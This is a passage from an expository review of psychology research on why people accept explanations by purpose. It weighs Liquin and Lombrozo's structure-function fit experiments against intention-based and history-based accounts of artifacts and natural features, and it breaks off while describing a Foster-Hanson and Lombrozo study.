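| Importance for survival | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Importance for attracting mates | 0.19 | 0.06 (not significant) |

Fit has the highest correlation in both columns. Because the ratings overlap, Liquin and Lombrozo also compared them in every possible combination, and fit always accounted for more of the variation than each rival. They then checked how stable this result was by drawing 1,000 new samples from their own data. With the real features, fit clearly beat how good the function is, how much it matters for survival, and how much it matters for attracting mates in at least 92% of the samples. It beat importance for reproduction in 75% and how good the feature is to have in only 66%. So the evidence that people care about fit, rather than about whether large paws are simply good to have,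 is fairly weak. The other five ratings together accounted for 41% of the variation in the fit ratings, so fit partly overlaps with them, though Liquin and Lombrozo are right that it doesn't reduce to them.

Oddly, fit still mattered when participants couldn't know what the feature was. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that participants made their own guesses. Someone who reads that dorastic mintels help with blending in might assume that they are a patterned body part and judge the fit accordingly, while someone else might imagine something different.

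They checked this by randomly shuffling the fit ratings among everyone who had judged the same feature and function, so that each participant's preference was paired with somebody else's rating. If people broadly agree on how well large paws suit balancing on rocks, somebody else's rating should still predict the preference reasonably well. If each person imagines a different feature, it shouldn't predict the preference at all.

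They shuffled the ratings 1,000 times for each experiment. With real features, the shuffled ratings still predicted preferences, with an average strength of 0.28 on a standardized scale. With meaningless features, the average was −0.02. So people seem to share a sense of how well thick fur suits keeping warm, but their ratings of meaningless features such as dorastic mintels reflected something particular to each person.

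This might explain why even an unnamed function weakened the preference for detail in the earlier experiment, if people guessed the function and judged the fit from their guess. In a further experiment, participants who were more confident that they could guess the function preferred detail slightly less, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

The first four experiments included only people who accept that evolution explains the origin of animals and plants. Liquin and Lombrozo excluded 125 people who rejected this, because those people couldn't be expected to rate evolutionary explanations in the usual way. They excluded another 316 who failed attention checks. The remaining 681 people all lived in the United States and took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Because of the first exclusion, the results don't show how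 people who think God made the yugren's paws judge these explanations, and a function would suggest a different history to them.

### False explanations that fit

In these four experiments, participants rated how satisfying an explanation would be if it were true. People can find an explanation satisfying without believing it, so the ratings don't show that good fit makes anyone accept an explanation. The fifth experiment asked people what they believed.

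The study repeated the timed task from *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* with 171 new participants, who judged 100 one-sentence explanations true or false. Thirty were unwarranted explanations by purpose, such as "particles collide in order to produce chemical reactions", and the other seventy were controls, some true and some false. Seventy-seven participants had about four seconds for each sentence, and the other 94 had no time limit. After a memory test, everyone rated the fit in each of the thirty unwarranted explanations, such as how well the earth's ozone layer fits the function of protecting the earth from ultraviolet light.

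On average, participants accepted 52% of the unwarranted explanations, which is close to the 47% that people from the Boston area had accepted in the earlier study. The better they thought the fit was, the more likely they were to accept an explanation. Liquin and Lombrozo's analysis gives the size of this effect in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For each extra point of fit on the seven-point scale, the odds of accepting the explanation were about 1.63 times as high for people under time pressure, and about 2.05 times as high for people without it. (The paper describes these figures as increases of 163% and 206% in probability, but they are multiples of the odds.)

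If a participant with a 50% chance of accepting an explanation rated its fit one point higher, their chance would be about 62% under time pressure and 67% without it. Without time pressure, the odds of accepting an explanation with a fit rating of 7 would be about 75 times the odds of accepting one with a rating of 1.

The relation was about as strong for sentences about living things as for sentences about the rest of nature, which the first four experiments had not tested because they were all about animals. This suggests that the same judgment could be at work when children say that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them, since points are fairly good at keeping animals off. But all the participants were adults, and nobody in Kelemen's studies rated fit.

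Liquin and Lombrozo considered whether people use fit for a quick first impression and then correct it if they have time to think about how the thing came about. If so, fit should matter more to people in a hurry, but it mattered less to them. One possible reason is that judging fit itself takes some effort. Another is that people in a hurry press the wrong button more often, which would weaken any relation between fit and their answers. The experiment can't distinguish these, and Liquin and Lombrozo leave open whether people use fit as a shortcut in place of a harder judgment about causes.

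As in earlier studies, people who had to hurry accepted more unwarranted explanations, with odds of acceptance about 1.67 times as high. But they also made more mistakes on the control sentences, 20% compared with 10% for people who took their time, and hurrying had about the same effect on both kinds of sentence. Kelemen and Rosset's case for a default preference rested on finding no such rise in errors on their controls. In this experiment, hurrying may have made people less accurate in general.

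Participants in the new study had four practice sentences instead of the earlier study's twenty, and they had no breaks. Mechanical Turk workers also earn more by working quickly, so even those without a time limit may have been hurrying. The earlier study had left out anyone who got fewer than 80% of the controls right, which would have kept its error rate down. So the new result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it suggests that the case for a default preference depends on which participants the researchers keep.

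Fit predicted which false explanations people accepted whether or not they were hurrying, so that evidence doesn't depend on any of this. But it has a different weakness, because participants rated only fit and not other possible influences, such as how important the function is. Colliding particles really do produce chemical reactions, so a participant who gives that pair a high rating may mean only that the collisions succeed in producing reactions. *Teleology beyond explanation*, by Joo, Yousif and Knobe, varied fit and success separately and found that fit had no significant effect on what people say a thing is for, but that experiment didn't ask participants to judge explanations.

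### Whether the rating follows the verdict

In the third, fourth and fifth experiments, people judged the explanations first and rated the fit afterwards. Liquin and Lombrozo acknowledge that the judgments could therefore have influenced the fit ratings. A participant who had decided that an explanation was good might conclude that the feature must suit the function, and rate the fit accordingly. Fit would then be a result of the judgment and couldn't explain it.

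They give three reasons to doubt this. One is that the question about fit mentions only a feature and a function, without suggesting that the function explains the feature. People should agree that the nose's shape is a good fit for holding up glasses and still deny that noses have that shape in order to hold up glasses. Similarly, participants rated the fit between colliding particles and chemical reactions highly, at 5.97 out of 7, although particles don't collide in order to produce reactions. But this example supports the reply only if many of the people who gave it a high rating had called the explanation false. If those people had accepted the explanation, we would expect the high rating under the objection too.

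Their second reason is that time pressure made people accept more explanations but had no effect on how they later rated the fit. If people inferred fit from their verdicts, changing the verdicts should have changed the ratings too. This is only weak evidence, because the ratings were made without time pressure, and a participant who had accepted a sentence in four seconds had plenty of time to reconsider it.

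Finally, Liquin and Lombrozo argue that judging fit is a much more basic ability than judging explanations. Children notice relations between form and function by eighteen months, and by the age of two they draw conclusions from them. A child who has seen several round things roll when pushed can work out that roundness is good for rolling. At this age children are only beginning to ask for and give explanations. Some primates and crows can also choose a tool whose physical properties suit their goal, though no animal other than humans explains anything in words. An ability that children and crows have without explanations is therefore unlikely to depend on explanations in adults.

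Children can probably see that a thing suits a job before they understand that people shape things to suit jobs. Kelemen, Seston and Saint Georges (2012), in *The Designing Mind*, report that three-year-olds are only beginning to understand how an artifact's structure relates to the function its maker intended, whereas four-year-olds understand this explicitly.

The argument from children and crows shows that people can judge fit without judging explanations, but not that they did so in these experiments. Choosing a good tool is also different from rating the fit between the ozone layer and ultraviolet protection on a scale of 1 to 7, and people might well base that rating on their opinion of the explanation.

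The meaningless features strengthen the objection. Participants could not see how well dorastic mintels suit camouflage, yet each person's fit ratings still correlated with their own preferences, though not with other people's. Liquin and Lombrozo explain this by saying that each person imagined a different feature. But we would equally expect this pattern if people first decided which explanation they liked and then gave it the better fit rating. The correlation for these features is therefore weak evidence that fit guides people's judgments.

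The real features provide better evidence. When Liquin and Lombrozo shuffled the ratings, people's preferences correlated with the fit ratings that others had given to the same feature and function. Nobody could have based their rating on a stranger's preference, so something about a pair like thick fur and warmth must have led people to give similar answers. That could be something other than fit, such as how natural it is to mention the two together. A more direct test would be to compare people who read about a function that suits the feature with people who read about one that doesn't. Liquin and Lombrozo randomly assigned functions of both kinds, but they combined the groups in their analysis and relied on each participant's own ratings.

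Even at face value, the effect of fit is modest. Fit explained 23% of the variation in preferences for real features and 11% for meaningless ones. Some of the rest is presumably noise, and some must come from the mechanistic detail, which people still valued on average. Other researchers have found that people also prefer explanations that are simple or that cover more cases, and nobody knows how people weigh these against fit.

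In the fifth experiment, people who agreed that "Nature is a powerful being" accepted more unwarranted explanations, and so did people who thought that God designed living things. Kelemen and her colleagues had found the same. Someone who believes in a designer has a reason to accept that the ozone layer exists to protect the earth, and may also think it fits that job well. Fit and beliefs about causes could therefore both influence the same answers.

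Liquin and Lombrozo also suggest that good fit might make it harder to learn about mechanisms. Other researchers have found that students who tend to think of natural phenomena as goal-directed learn natural selection less well. If the good fit of an eye or a wing encourages that way of thinking, lessons might work better when they keep students from treating fit as an explanation, but no one has tested this.

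They didn't test in any detail explanations of artifacts, such as "chairs are flat so you can sit on them", or of deliberate actions, such as "Alice raised her voice to get the classroom's attention". In both cases people usually know that somebody had a purpose in mind, and may not need to work it out from the shape of the chair or the volume of the voice.

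## The views that the maker's intention or present use decides

Kelemen thinks all our talk of purposes comes from what people know about deliberate actions and things made for a reason, such as chairs. On her account, people first understand a purpose as something an agent has in mind, so someone who says that rocks are pointy to keep animals off is treating the rocks as if somebody had made them.

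*Function, goals and intention* (Kelemen, 1999) traces the habit back to infancy. Between about nine and eighteen months, babies come to see that people act to achieve goals, and they will finish an action that someone else left incomplete. One-year-olds copy an adult's action on an object if it looks purposeful but not if it looks arbitrary, even when both actions have much the same effect. Most of the objects around them are artifacts, which are there because someone uses them for something.

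*Are Children "Intuitive Theists"?* (Kelemen, 2004) proposes that children come to explain objects by purpose in three steps. A child first sees a cup as a means to somebody's goal of drinking, then as being *for* drinking, and finally as existing because somebody wanted people to drink from it. When she later sees a mountain and doesn't know how it got there, she turns to the kind of cause she knows best and supposes that someone put it there for a reason.

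This resembles the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's view that young children believe people made everything because they can't yet think about physical causes. But later research found that babies already reason about physical causes, and that preschoolers know people make cups but not oceans. On Kelemen's view, children need only think that some agent, not necessarily a human, made the mountain.

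The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra offer a rival account in which purposes don't depend on minds. They showed infants of nine to twelve months a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. When they removed the rectangle, the infants looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across, as though the needless jump surprised them. Gergely and Csibra conclude that infants expect a movement to make sense in its surroundings, without thinking that the circle wants anything. If so, people's sense of what objects are for could also start without any idea of a maker.

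Kelemen replies that a vacuum cleaner is for sucking up dirt only because somebody designed it for somebody to use, even if a statement of its purpose mentions neither of them. She adds that people who learn about natural selection habitually turn it into a story in which nature, or the animal, wants something. That is good evidence that people easily fall back on intentions, but it doesn't show that they need an intention to see a purpose. Plenty of people can say that hearts are for pumping blood without thinking of anyone who wanted it pumped.

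### Belief in a maker

If Kelemen is right, people who think somebody made the natural world should see more purposes in it. The psychologist Margaret Evans asked American children how the first sun bear got here. Eight- to ten-year-olds favoured the answer that God made it, whether or not they came from fundamentalist homes. She found children moving away from that answer only among eleven- to thirteen-year-olds from non-fundamentalist homes.

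Kelemen and DiYanni compared belief in purposes and belief in a maker in the same British children, aged six to ten. The children chose between purposes and physical causes for animals, natural objects and events, and later said whether each thing "just happened" or someone or something made it. The researchers arranged the questions so that the children couldn't just match their later answers to their earlier ones. The two beliefs still went together. The children named people as the makers of artifacts and God as the maker of nature.

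Kelemen leaves open whether children come up with a designer by themselves or are just quick to take up the religious ideas of the adults around them, because a correlation in British schoolchildren fits both. Parents' answers to children's questions don't seem to be the source, since parents mostly give causes.

Among adults, religious people also accept more unwarranted explanations by purpose. In three large online studies, Roberts, Handley and Polito (2021), in *The Design Stance, Intentional Stance, and Teleological Beliefs*, found that a general readiness to accept false explanations could not account for this link. They also found that belief in supernatural agents and anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit non-human things with minds, independently predicted acceptance of explanations by purpose.

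People seem to see intention in nature in two different ways. They may think that God made a river for a purpose, or that the river itself wants to reach the sea. Roberts (2022), in *Teleological beliefs about biological and nonbiological natural entities*, a thesis reporting nine studies, treats these as separate routes to the same belief. Roberts also found that, for both, seeing intention in nature was associated with accepting purposes only when the elements of the explanation were causally related, so even people who see a mind behind nature don't accept just any purpose for it.

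All of this evidence is correlational, and something else could produce both beliefs. Zemla, Steiner and Sloman found that people who go with their first intuitions accept more unfounded purposes than people who think analytically, and that those who accept such purposes are more likely to be religious. Roberts and colleagues also found that participants who resisted tempting wrong answers to simple reasoning problems accepted fewer purposes. Someone who seldom questions a first impression might therefore come to believe in both a designer and a purpose without inferring either from the other.

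People also explain by purpose where they may have no designer in mind. In *Explanation by essence*, Rose and Nichols showed 150 adults pictures of either artifacts, such as a can opener, or animals, such as a bee. Participants named the features that make the thing what it is, then explained why it has them. For artifacts, 79% of the answers cited only a purpose and none cited only an underlying cause. For animals, too, participants overwhelmingly gave purposes, although they could have mentioned DNA. In a later experiment, participants cited causes instead for some non-living kinds, including lead, oxygen and platinum.

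Rose and Nichols think people understand the features of a vulture much as they understand those of a bottle opener, by seeing that they make sense given the job, and that this doesn't require belief in a designer. They didn't check whether their participants had a designer in mind. But Lombrozo and Carey's students accepted the lemur's large eyes as an adaptation while denying that anybody wanted them large, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a purpose must be somebody's intention. Kelemen's claim is safer if it covers only where the habit of explaining by purpose comes from and what people fall back on when they know nothing better.

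### Teapots that water flowers

The intention view is strongest for artifacts because they have makers. Kelemen and Carey (2007) argue that people's concepts of artifacts have a causal and explanatory structure, much as their concepts of natural kinds do. Someone who knows why a maker made a thing can work out why it has its parts and what it should do, even if it is broken.

Kelemen tested how much the maker's purpose counts against a later use. In one story, Lucy makes an object to keep coffee warm and gives it to Joe, who never uses it for coffee and ends up putting his hamster in it. Depending on the version, Joe does this by accident or on purpose, and once or often. In every version, preschoolers and adults said the object was for keeping coffee warm. They reasoned the same way about an invented animal, the footle, which uses a body part to knock fruit off trees. Even when one footle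 only ever used the part to splash itself with water, they said it was for knocking down fruit.

Matan and Carey (2001), in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, asked instead what kind of thing an object is. If somebody made it for making tea and somebody else now waters flowers with it, is it a teapot or a watering can? Adults went by the original function. Four- and six-year-olds tended to do the same, but the four-year-olds' answers depended partly on which option they heard first. Matan and Carey therefore concluded that the maker's intention doesn't organize children's concepts of artifacts until about six. Kelemen attributes the younger children's unstable answers to the use of familiar objects, which may have led them to choose the first function they heard.

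German and Johnson found that five-year-olds used the designer's intention to decide what to call an unfamiliar object, but didn't reliably use it to decide what the object was "really for". German and Johnson suspect that young children know only that makers get to name what they make. Even among adults, more than half chose the designed function half the time or less. Kelemen thinks some unintended quality of the objects may explain this, which is possible, but the result also fits the idea that people use "for" more loosely than she supposes.

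Defeyter, Avons and German (2007) describe a long-running disagreement over whether design begins to matter to children at about four or about six. Truxaw et al. (2006) doubt that the evidence for the earlier age is about makers, since three- and four-year-olds who go by function may be responding to any sensible goal that an object could serve, whoever had it. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) asked children both kinds of question about the same objects and found that they used different information for each. Children named an object by what its designer intended only if the other use was idiosyncratic, such as one person's odd use of it.

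The object's physical structure is another rival to the maker's intention. In *Assessing the Causal Structure of Function* (2004), Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman propose that people combine intention, use and structure in one causal model. In their model, a mop's physical structure and what somebody does with it are the immediate causes of the function that people see in it. The designer's intention and the user's goal are distant causes, which matter because of what they lead to. Someone who knows exactly how the mop is built and watches a person drag it over a wet floor therefore has little left to learn from its design history. That history is more useful to someone who hasn't seen the mop properly.

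This seems to contradict Matan and Carey, who found that adults went by an object's original function rather than its present one. But a person can say that the object works well as a watering can and still call it a teapot. The two theories disagree about what is basic in people's concepts of artifacts, while the researchers mostly asked different questions in their experiments. People who are asked what kind of thing an object is tend to go by what its maker intended, and those asked what function it performs tend to go by its structure and use.

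### When the whole town changes its mind

The case of Joe and his hamster involves only one person's odd habit. Siegel and Callanan told adults and children about an object made to trap bugs that many people now use to collect raindrops. Adults and children as young as five tended to say it was for collecting raindrops. The maker hadn't changed his mind, and the object could do both jobs, so the new users must have made the difference.

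Joo and colleagues think this happens because saying what a thing is for and explaining it by its purpose are separate judgments. For example, if everyone in an office uses an old dictionary as a doorstop and nobody opens it, people may say that it is for holding the door, but nobody would say that this is why it has pages of words in alphabetical order.

Their first experiment had 800 online participants, who each read one story. In one story, somebody makes metal tubes as drinking straws, and everyone in the town later agrees that the tubes should be windchimes, used only for making music. Half the participants read the reverse, in which the tubes started as windchimes and became straws. One group then rated how far they agreed that the tubes "are the way that they are so that" they can make music in the wind, and another rated how far they agreed that the tubes "are for" making music in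 the wind. In other stories, blankets became towels, ice cube trays became organizers, and washboards became percussion instruments, or the reverse. The table shows the average agreement on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Question | Original purpose | New purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Does it explain why the object is the way it is? | 4.92 | 3.09 |
| Is it what the object is for? | 3.88 | 4.36 |

Because the stories were reversed, participants judged the same purpose of the same tubes after two different histories. How well metal tubes suit making music therefore can't explain the gap of nearly two points on the first question. This strongly supports the view that causal history decides which purposes explain an object.

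Joo and colleagues go further and say their participants thought that only the designed purpose could explain the objects' features. But the average answer, 3.09, is only a little below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, and answers varied widely, so quite a few people must have accepted the new purpose as an explanation. These people may have read "so that" loosely, or thought that the town had kept the tubes as they are for the music.

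On the second question the new purpose scored higher, but only by half a point, and Joo and colleagues had not planned that comparison. The answers also clustered near the two ends of the scale. Perhaps people treat "is it for music?" as a yes-or-no question. Or perhaps "is for" has two meanings, one tied to the original intention and the other to current practice, and different people had different meanings in mind. Joo and colleagues mention that people sometimes speak of a "true purpose" in this way, as when someone complains that philosophers today have betrayed the true purpose of philosophy, by which they don't mean what philosophers now do.

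In the next two experiments, with 768 participants each, people judged only what the objects were for. The aim was to find out which part of the town's decision mattered. A town can agree that its windchimes should be straws but keep hanging them in the garden, or people can start drinking through them without any agreement. One experiment therefore varied separately whether everybody or nobody used the objects for the new purpose and whether everybody or nobody agreed that they should. The other combined use and agreement again, and varied whether the objects were any good for the new purpose.

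| What the story varied | If so | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody uses the object for the new purpose | 4.18 | 2.96 |
| Everybody agrees that it should have the new purpose | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| The town has adopted the new purpose in both ways | 3.45 | 2.95 |
| The object is good at the new job | 3.91 | 2.49 |

All of these differences are significant. Use and agreement each raised the ratings, and neither depended on the other. Success made a bigger difference than the town's practice, and the combined results are more uneven than they appear in the table. The town's practice hardly mattered when the objects were good at the new job, with scores of 4.00 if the town had adopted it and 3.83 if it hadn't. It mattered more when they were bad at the job, with scores of 2.92 and 2.07.

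Ordinary language is another problem for the view that present use decides. People park their cars as often as they drive them, but "cars are for parking" sounds wrong. Korman and Khemlani, in *Teleological generics*, study general statements like this one, which are about a kind of thing rather than particular items. They argue that people accept "cars are for driving" because they see driving as part of what it is to be a car. A car that isn't for driving is strange in a way that a car without a radio is not.

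Korman and Khemlani reject the other accounts for these statements too. "Eyes are for blinking" sounds as wrong as the sentence about parking, although eyes are well suited to blinking. And people who agree that cars are for driving deny that driving is a consequence of cars, which Wright's first condition would require. These are objections to using history or fit to settle what a kind of thing is for. But Wright's conditions concern why a thing is there, and Korman and Khemlani grant that they may still work for that.

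Knowing what a thing is for can be useful even if it explains nothing. Joo and colleagues imagine a child who sees a microwave for the first time. If somebody tells her it is for heating food, she can predict what other people will do with it and work out how to use it herself, without knowing anything about the engineers. The maker's plan, the habits of the people around her, what they think proper and what the machine does well are all useful for this, which may be why they all affect people's answers about what a thing is for.

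### The crayons and the fireworks

An object that does a job well usually has a form that suits the job, so participants who heard that the tubes made fine windchimes may have been responding to fit. Joo and colleagues ran a last experiment to separate performance from fit, with 800 new participants and four new objects: charcoal crayons, a mirror, photo paper and nail polish.

In the crayon story, five chemicals get into the mixture by accident during manufacture, and the crayons still work normally. Later, people setting off fireworks need something to "pyrronify" their materials, an invented word for a job that requires something to turn bright yellow when it burns. In the version with good fit, crayons don't normally need the five chemicals, but these happen to be exactly the ones usually involved in this colour change. In the version without it, the chemicals are relevant to the crayons'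 ordinary job but not to the new one. The crayons then either turn bright yellow or don't. Participants rated whether the crayons were for pyrronifying.

Crayons and other objects that succeeded averaged 3.19, compared with 1.46 for those that failed. Fit made no significant difference, whether the objects succeeded or not. There were 800 participants and the effect of success was large, so this kind of fit probably has little or no effect on what people say a thing is for.

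But Liquin and Lombrozo mean a fit that people can judge for themselves, such as whether thick fur would keep an animal warm, and these participants had to trust that five unnamed chemicals were the right ones. In one version they also read that crayons with exactly the right chemicals failed to turn yellow, which is a reason to doubt that the crayons suited the job at all. The dictionary's classification is also doubtful. Joo and colleagues count it as a poor fit for holding doors because most of its features have nothing to do with doors, but its thickness and weight are what hold the door.

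The null result doesn't bear on explanations by purpose, because nobody in this experiment judged one. Asking participants to do so would not have helped much. They all knew that the chemicals had got in by accident, which is a good reason to deny that the crayons contain them for the sake of fireworks, however well the chemicals fit that function. Liquin and Lombrozo's proposal is about people who don't know the history. To test it with the crayons, researchers would have to ask participants why the chemicals are there without telling them about the accident.

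## Whether fit counts by itself or as a sign of history

Someone who knows nothing of the accident at the crayon factory, and learns that the crayons contain exactly the five chemicals that make things burn yellow, may well suspect that the manufacturer put them in for that reason. They should drop the idea once they hear about the accident. A person who reasons like this cares about history all along, and fit matters only as a clue to it. But people could also go by fit without giving history a thought. Saying that people judge explanations by fit can therefore mean at least three things:

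- Fit is evidence. A good fit makes it more likely that the function helped to produce the feature, and people accept the explanation because they draw that conclusion.
- Fit is a shortcut. People ask whether the feature suits the function because that is easier than working out how the feature arose, and they accept the explanation without reaching any view about its history.
- Fit is enough. If a feature suits a function well, it is there for that function, however it arose.

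Liquin and Lombrozo hold that structure-function fit is evidence of how a thing came about, and they leave open whether it is also a shortcut. They reject the idea that fit alone is enough to justify an explanation by purpose, because they think such an explanation is warranted only if the thing came about in the right way.

Philosophers who define functions without history come closest to saying that fit is enough. Robert Cummins, for example, would say that the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is what it contributes to the body, whatever its past. Lombrozo and Carey grant that this view accounts for the claim that hearts are for pumping blood. It can also explain why hearts beat as they do. But it has trouble explaining why there are hearts at all, since what hearts will do can't have produced them.

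The view that accepting an explanation by purpose depends on history and the view that it depends on fit are closer than they look, and Lombrozo is an author of the main study on each side. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022), in *How "is" shapes "ought" for folk-biological concepts*, combine the two views. They write that people can rarely observe whether a function helped to produce a feature, but can infer it from things that are easier to see, such as fit. On this account, history is the standard, and fit is one sign that a feature meets it.

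### How much fit can reveal about history

Fit could work as evidence of a feature's history. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a feature has an 80% chance of fitting a function well if it arose because it serves that function, and a 5% chance if it arose any other way. A good fit is then sixteen times as likely if the function helped to produce the feature as if it didn't.

How confident a good fit should make someone depends on how likely they already thought it was that the function had helped. If they gave it an even chance, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about 0.94. If they gave it only a 1% chance, the same fit raises the probability to about 0.14. The table also shows the effect of a poor fit.

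| Chance before considering the fit | After finding a good fit | After finding a poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 17% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0% (a known accident) | 0% | 0% |

The 50% might suit a part of an animal's body, and the 1% a point on a rock. Lombrozo and Carey suggested that people use the kind of thing an object is as a cue to its history, and this arithmetic shows how that cue could combine with fit. The kind of thing sets a person's starting estimate, and fit raises or lowers it. That would explain why adults can accept that fur is for warmth but reject the idea that it is for smelling.

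A person who starts out giving a 1% chance that rocks are pointy to keep animals off should still doubt it, even if points do this very well. With these numbers, good fit raises the probability of the explanation above 50% only for people who start above about 6%. Someone who believes that God designed the natural world will often start above that. So if fit is evidence, religious people could accept more unwarranted explanations by purpose than other people, even if everyone agrees about how good the fit is.

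The bottom row matters most for the dispute. Someone already certain that a feature arose by accident can learn nothing about its history from its fit.

### Noses and glasses

Noses and glasses are well shaped for each other. Glasses have a curved bridge because noses stick out, but noses don't stick out in order to hold up glasses. If fit were enough to justify an explanation by purpose, both explanations would be acceptable.

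The asymmetry is consistent with the claim that fit is evidence. The 5% in the example rests on the assumption that a feature seldom matches a function unless the function helped to produce it. But opticians make glasses to match noses, so a good fit is nearly certain whatever noses evolved for. Suppose the chance of a good fit is 95% even if noses did not evolve to hold up glasses. The fit is then no reason to think that they did, and someone who began at 50% should drop to about 46%. So fit is good evidence only for a person who has no other explanation for it.

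The high rating participants gave to the fit between colliding particles and chemical reactions is a different problem, because neither has adapted to the other. The collisions fit the reactions only in the sense that they cause them, and every cause fits its effect in that way. Someone who takes this kind of fit as evidence of purpose overlooks how easily it arises without one.

People who use fit as a shortcut would make this mistake because they never ask which of the two things explains the other. But people who treat fit as evidence could also make it if they misjudge how often a good fit arises without a purpose. We can't tell from the high rating alone whether people used fit as a shortcut or as evidence.

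### Two results that are hard to compare

Two results seem to bear on the dispute. Few people accepted an explanation by purpose when the feature arose by accident in a story, even though it served the purpose well. With no mention of a feature's history, people accepted false explanations by purpose about half the time.

| | Accident stories (Lombrozo and Carey) | Unwarranted explanations (Liquin and Lombrozo) |
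|---|---|---|
| Participants | 36 Harvard undergraduates | 171 adults on Mechanical Turk |
| What each person judged | One accident story about invented people or animals | 30 sentences about the real world |
| History | The story describes an accident | The sentence leaves it out |
| Fit | Nobody rated it, but the feature did the job | Each participant rated it afterwards |
| Question | Is the answer true of the story and to the point? | Is the sentence true or false? |
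| Acceptance of the purpose | 17% | 52% |

We can't conclude that knowing the history accounts for the difference of 35 percentage points, because too much else differs. The Harvard students were probably better educated than the online participants, and in the study of physical scientists, people with doctorates accepted fewer false explanations by purpose. Almost half the online participants had only about four seconds per sentence. The students also saw the correct answer, that Sally had enlarged the caves accidentally, on the same page as the purpose. They found accidental explanations more satisfying in accident stories than in the others, and Lombrozo and Carey suggest that this was because those explanations had no real competitor. A purpose may seem less satisfying when it appears beside a plainly correct answer than when it appears alone.

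People may also know the history even when it is left out. Some of the online participants must have known why earthworms tunnel, for example, so the 52% may understate how often people would accept a well-fitting purpose if they knew nothing else.

Comparisons within each study are safer. Lombrozo and Carey's students accepted the explanation by purpose far more often after a design story than after an accident story, although the feature worked just as well in both. This is strong evidence that fit alone isn't enough, at least for adults deciding whether to accept an explanation. It also shows that people don't use fit as a shortcut when they are given the history and have time to read it.

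Liquin and Lombrozo's fifth experiment shows that people accept unwarranted explanations more often when they think the fit is good. All three claims predict this result when nobody has stated the history, so the experiment doesn't show why fit matters.

### Satisfaction when the history is settled

In Liquin and Lombrozo's other four experiments, people rated how satisfying explanations would be if they were true. One explanation in the third experiment was that yugrens have large paws because of natural selection, since large paws are better for detecting predators. Anyone who assumes this is true already accepts that history, so they don't need fit as evidence for it. Yet participants still tended to prefer the explanations whose functions they thought fit better.

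This is the best evidence that fit counts by itself, though only towards how good an explanation seems. Liquin and Lombrozo treat fit both as provisional evidence that an explanation is warranted and as an influence on how good it seems. Fit may have this influence because a function that suits a feature explains more of its details. For example, keeping warm explains why fur is thick, but spotting prey in dim light does not.

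But people may not be able to assume an explanation is true just because an experimenter asks them to. Someone who can't see how large paws would help detect predators might still doubt the explanation and rate it lower for that reason, in which case fit would be serving as evidence that the explanation is true.

How satisfying people find an explanation also depends on things unrelated to its truth. In *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo had 412 online participants rate explanations of invented organisms and objects from 1 to 9. One organism, the glenta, rises to the ocean's surface during the day. An explanation by purpose was that rising helps it replenish its oxygen, and a mechanistic one was that light-seeking receptors control its motion.

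Some participants expected to make predictions afterwards about new organisms and objects based on whether these had the same needs or purposes, and others based on whether they had the same internal parts and processes. Explanations by purpose averaged 7.49 in the first group and 6.57 in the second, while mechanistic explanations averaged 6.64 and 7.44.

In a second experiment, with 496 people, goals again affected how good the explanations seemed. Participants then judged how probable some further explanations were, and their goals had no detectable effect on these judgments. Vasilyeva and her colleagues give the null result little weight, because the task came at the end, when the effect of the goals may have worn off. Satisfaction can evidently change by almost a point when nothing about the thing or its history has changed. We therefore can't assume that whatever makes an explanation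 by purpose more satisfying also makes people accept it.

### When people can't check the history

If fit is a shortcut, people should rely on it most when they lack the time or knowledge to make the harder judgment about causes.

The evidence from hurrying goes the other way. When Liquin and Lombrozo's participants took their time, fit mattered more to them and they accepted fewer unwarranted explanations overall, so having more time reduced acceptance most for the explanations that people thought fit badly. They seem to have used the time to reject purposes that didn't suit the thing. We wouldn't expect this if they had spent the time recalling a thing's history, such as how the ozone layer formed.

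But careless answers from people in a hurry could produce the same pattern. Many people also never learned how the ozone layer formed, so they cannot recall it no matter how long they think.

People may also not think to check how something came about. Liquin and Lombrozo cite research in which participants led to think about functions overestimated how well they understood mechanisms. Someone who sees how well suited the ozone layer is to blocking ultraviolet light might likewise feel that they know why it is there. If so, people could use fit as a shortcut even with unlimited time.

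Alzheimer's disease provides a different kind of test because it can damage people's knowledge of how things came to be. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist*, Lombrozo suspected that the childhood preference for purposes lasts a lifetime and is only hidden by what people learn about natural causes. She expected the preference to return as dementia weakened that learning. In *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease*, an early report of the work, Lombrozo and Zaitchik (2006) suggest that patients may have lost this knowledge or may no longer be able to access it.

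The full study, which they published with Kelemen in 2007, found that the patients systematically preferred explanations by purpose, including ones that healthy adults reject. This supports the idea that knowledge of causes normally keeps people from accepting such explanations. It is also a problem for the claim that fit is enough. Rain suits drinking equally well whoever is judging, so if people required only good fit, healthy adults should also accept that rain exists so that plants and animals can drink.

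The study can't show whether the patients treated fit as evidence or used it as a shortcut, since in both cases losing causal knowledge would leave them with nothing to override fit. It also doesn't rule out Kelemen's view that people explain by purpose by default, whatever the fit. A further study could test this by offering patients purposes that plainly don't fit, such as that rain exists to keep rocks warm. Patients should reject these if fit guides them, but accept many of them if they simply prefer purposes. Alzheimer's disease also impairs memory and reasoning in general, so the patients differ from healthy people in more than their knowledge of causes.

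### Changing the history while the function stays the same

Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo come closer to separating fit from history. In one of their studies, 197 adults in the United States saw five pictures of each of four invented animals. The pictures of each animal differed in one feature, such as the number of spots, and participants learned which version was most common.

Half the participants read that the animals lived undisturbed in their natural habitat. The other half read that people had bred the animals in captivity and that temporary accidents had produced the current pattern, such as the loss of some eggs when an incubator broke. Everyone then explained the pattern in their own words.

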